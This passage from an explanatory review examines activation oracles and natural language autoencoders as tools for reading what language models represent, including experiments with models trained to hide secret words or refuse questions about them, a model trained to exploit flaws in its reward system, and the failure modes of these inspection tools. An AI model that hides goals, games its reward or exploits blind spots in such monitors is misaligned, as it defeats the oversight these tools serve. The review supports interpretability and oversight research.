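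Torrielli and colleagues tested secret words rather than names. They chose secret words over PersonaQA partly because oracles answer few PersonaQA questions correctly, which leaves too few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

### Oracles that stop reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on states from the model it inspects can make the oracle worse at reporting what that model hides. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"), then trained oracles on states from these copies.

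The effect was clearest for models that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named their hidden words 94 per cent of the time. The rate was 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word, and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same one. When models had been trained to refuse questions about their hidden word, every oracle recovered it less often, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

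Information about the hidden word still seems to reach the oracle. A linear probe could identify the word from the oracle's own states at layer 33 far more often than chance. Bersia and Gaintseva also removed the oracle's additional weights from one group of layers at a time, and the word's probability recovered most when they removed them from layers 18 to 23. The oracle therefore appears to have learned not to output a word that it could still represent.

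The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present in nearly all the training states but was hardly ever the answer to a question. The same could happen with a person who appears throughout the training data. This seems unlikely for most entities, since ordinary training covers many different texts. The experiment used one model and five common nouns, with no names, so it shows only that such blind spots are possible.

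### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the inspected model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original state from this description alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one under study, and a learned affine map turns its state at the final token into the reconstruction.

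If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ the description, training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed states:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average state:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

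A reconstructor that always returned the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a state from a later layer in place of an embedding. Both copies therefore train first on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a piece of text and describes what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of the text. This stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style.

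The verbalizer isn't asked a particular question, so its descriptions contain fewer prompted guesses. If a description mentions Diana unprompted, that is better evidence that the state represents her than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether it does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained verbalizers to answer questions, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

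Each autoencoder is trained for a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so researchers must train one for every layer of interest to find where an entity first appears. The choice of layer can also change the findings. In a model trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system, descriptions from an autoencoder just before the midpoint included this motive, while those from one at two-thirds depth included only particular behaviours that followed from it.

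### Why good reconstruction allows false claims

The objective scores a description as a whole, so a false claim lowers the score only slightly if the reconstructor ignores it and most of the description is useful. A false claim can even raise the score. Suppose a text is about the Korean Joseon dynasty and the description wrongly says that the text mentions King Jungjong. The name is still associated with the right country and period, so including it may bring the reconstruction closer to the original state.

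True claims about an entity can also come from outside the state. If the verbalizer writes "Diana, Princess of Wales", the reconstructor can read her name and add facts about her in its own layers. Its output may then closely match a state that contained those facts, even if the verbalizer recovered only the name. Adding "born in 1961" to the description could make little difference to the reconstruction, or could improve it only by making it clearer who she is. Good reconstruction is therefore better evidence that the description identifies the right person than that its facts came from the state.

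An autoencoder's fraction of variance explained (FVE) may depend little even on whether it identifies the right entity. Sakata and colleagues separated entities well using 20 dimensions of Llama 2's hidden states. If identity accounts for only a small part of the variance, an autoencoder could reach an FVE of 0.7 by describing the topic and grammar while naming the wrong person.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an initialization study showing that reconstruction and truth can be only loosely connected. Researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5 7B, one starting with Claude's normal descriptions and the other with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the two had a similar fraction of variance explained (FVE), at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6 per cent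 of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and 0.7 per cent of the second's. The first autoencoder's figure had been 21 per cent before training.

The false descriptions usually still included the correct end of the text, which may explain much of this. An autoencoder that started with only the part of the descriptions about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. At "Diana, Princess of Wales", a description might therefore score well largely because it gives "Wales" as the end of the text, even if it doesn't identify Diana.

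Lek and colleagues also identified a purely mathematical limitation. When the original and reconstructed states both have length 1, the lowest possible average error for a given description is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the states that fit the description. Imagine four equally likely states that point up, down, left and right. A description that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the error remains 2. The description has become more informative without earning any more reward. Real hidden states are unlikely to cancel so neatly, but the example shows that the objective can overlook useful distinctions.

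### How often the descriptions are wrong

To measure false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states with the source text. The text supported about 64 per cent of claims about general themes, 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. The 28 per cent figure is the most direct result on entities in these studies, and it is poor. Many of the unsupported claims were related to the text, as with the Korean king.

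Lek and colleagues found even higher rates in open models. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, counted a claim as wrong if the source text contradicted it or didn't support it. They tested autoencoders released by Anthropic, retrained the same design, and compared both with their own version, Flow-NLA:

| Inspected model | Released by Anthropic | Retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
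| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | not tested | 81% | 73% |

The released autoencoders for two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, had a rate of about 76 per cent. During retraining, a combined measure of wrong claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. The two groups used different models and judges, so it is unclear why their results differ.

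The judges saw the source text but not the contents of the hidden state, so these figures aren't strictly rates of confabulation. If a text mentions Michael Jordan without naming his sport, a judge might count "basketball" as unsupported even though subject enrichment had added it to the state. The test could therefore penalise descriptions for including the information about entities that researchers hope to find.

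It can't excuse every error, however. One source text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as "Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames resemble the end of "Grizzell", so the state may have preserved part of its spelling. Phi-2 made similar errors in Morand and colleagues' experiment, sometimes recovering the kind of person but not the individual.

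The descriptions can be useful despite these errors. A judge that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 77 to 86 per cent of classification questions about the source texts. Two of the twelve tasks concerned the presence of an entity or an exact name, but Lek and colleagues report only the average across all twelve.

They also paired each text with a similar one that required a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. This ratio later rose to between three and eleven. But the difference came more from the other description misleading the judge than from the right one helping it.

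In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor instead receives the description and a noisy copy of the hidden state, and has to work out what noise was added. In the example with four directions, the noisy copy may leave up and right almost equally likely, so a description that rules out up helps the reconstructor identify the noise. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while making fewer unsupported claims, but at least 61 per cent of its claims were still wrong by this measure. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the methods may have contributed to the improvement.

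### Checking a description

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company's researchers read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm them by other methods. This approach may be enough to learn that a model is processing text about British royalty, but a claim that the model represents Diana depends on a specific name in the description.

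Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two ways of checking individual claims. Claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. Recurrence is of limited use for names, because the model hasn't read Diana's full title before "Wales", and a repeated "Diana" at later tokens could reflect information that attention has copied from her name. The repetition would then support identifying her as Diana, but it wouldn't show that the state at "Wales" was complete at that layer.

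An intervention can test whether the model uses what a description mentions. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of its state at the end of the first line, changing the rabbit to a mouse and making matching changes, such as carrots to cheese. They reconstructed a state from each version and added the scaled difference between the two to the model's actual state. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Replacing the whole state with the reconstruction from the edited description didn't change the rhyme.

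Researchers could use the same method to replace Diana with Alexandra, an earlier Princess of Wales, and test whether the model's answers change to match. If they did, that would show that the model can use the difference between the two women at that layer. But the reconstructor would have produced that difference from their names, so it would take another test to show whether the original state contained it.
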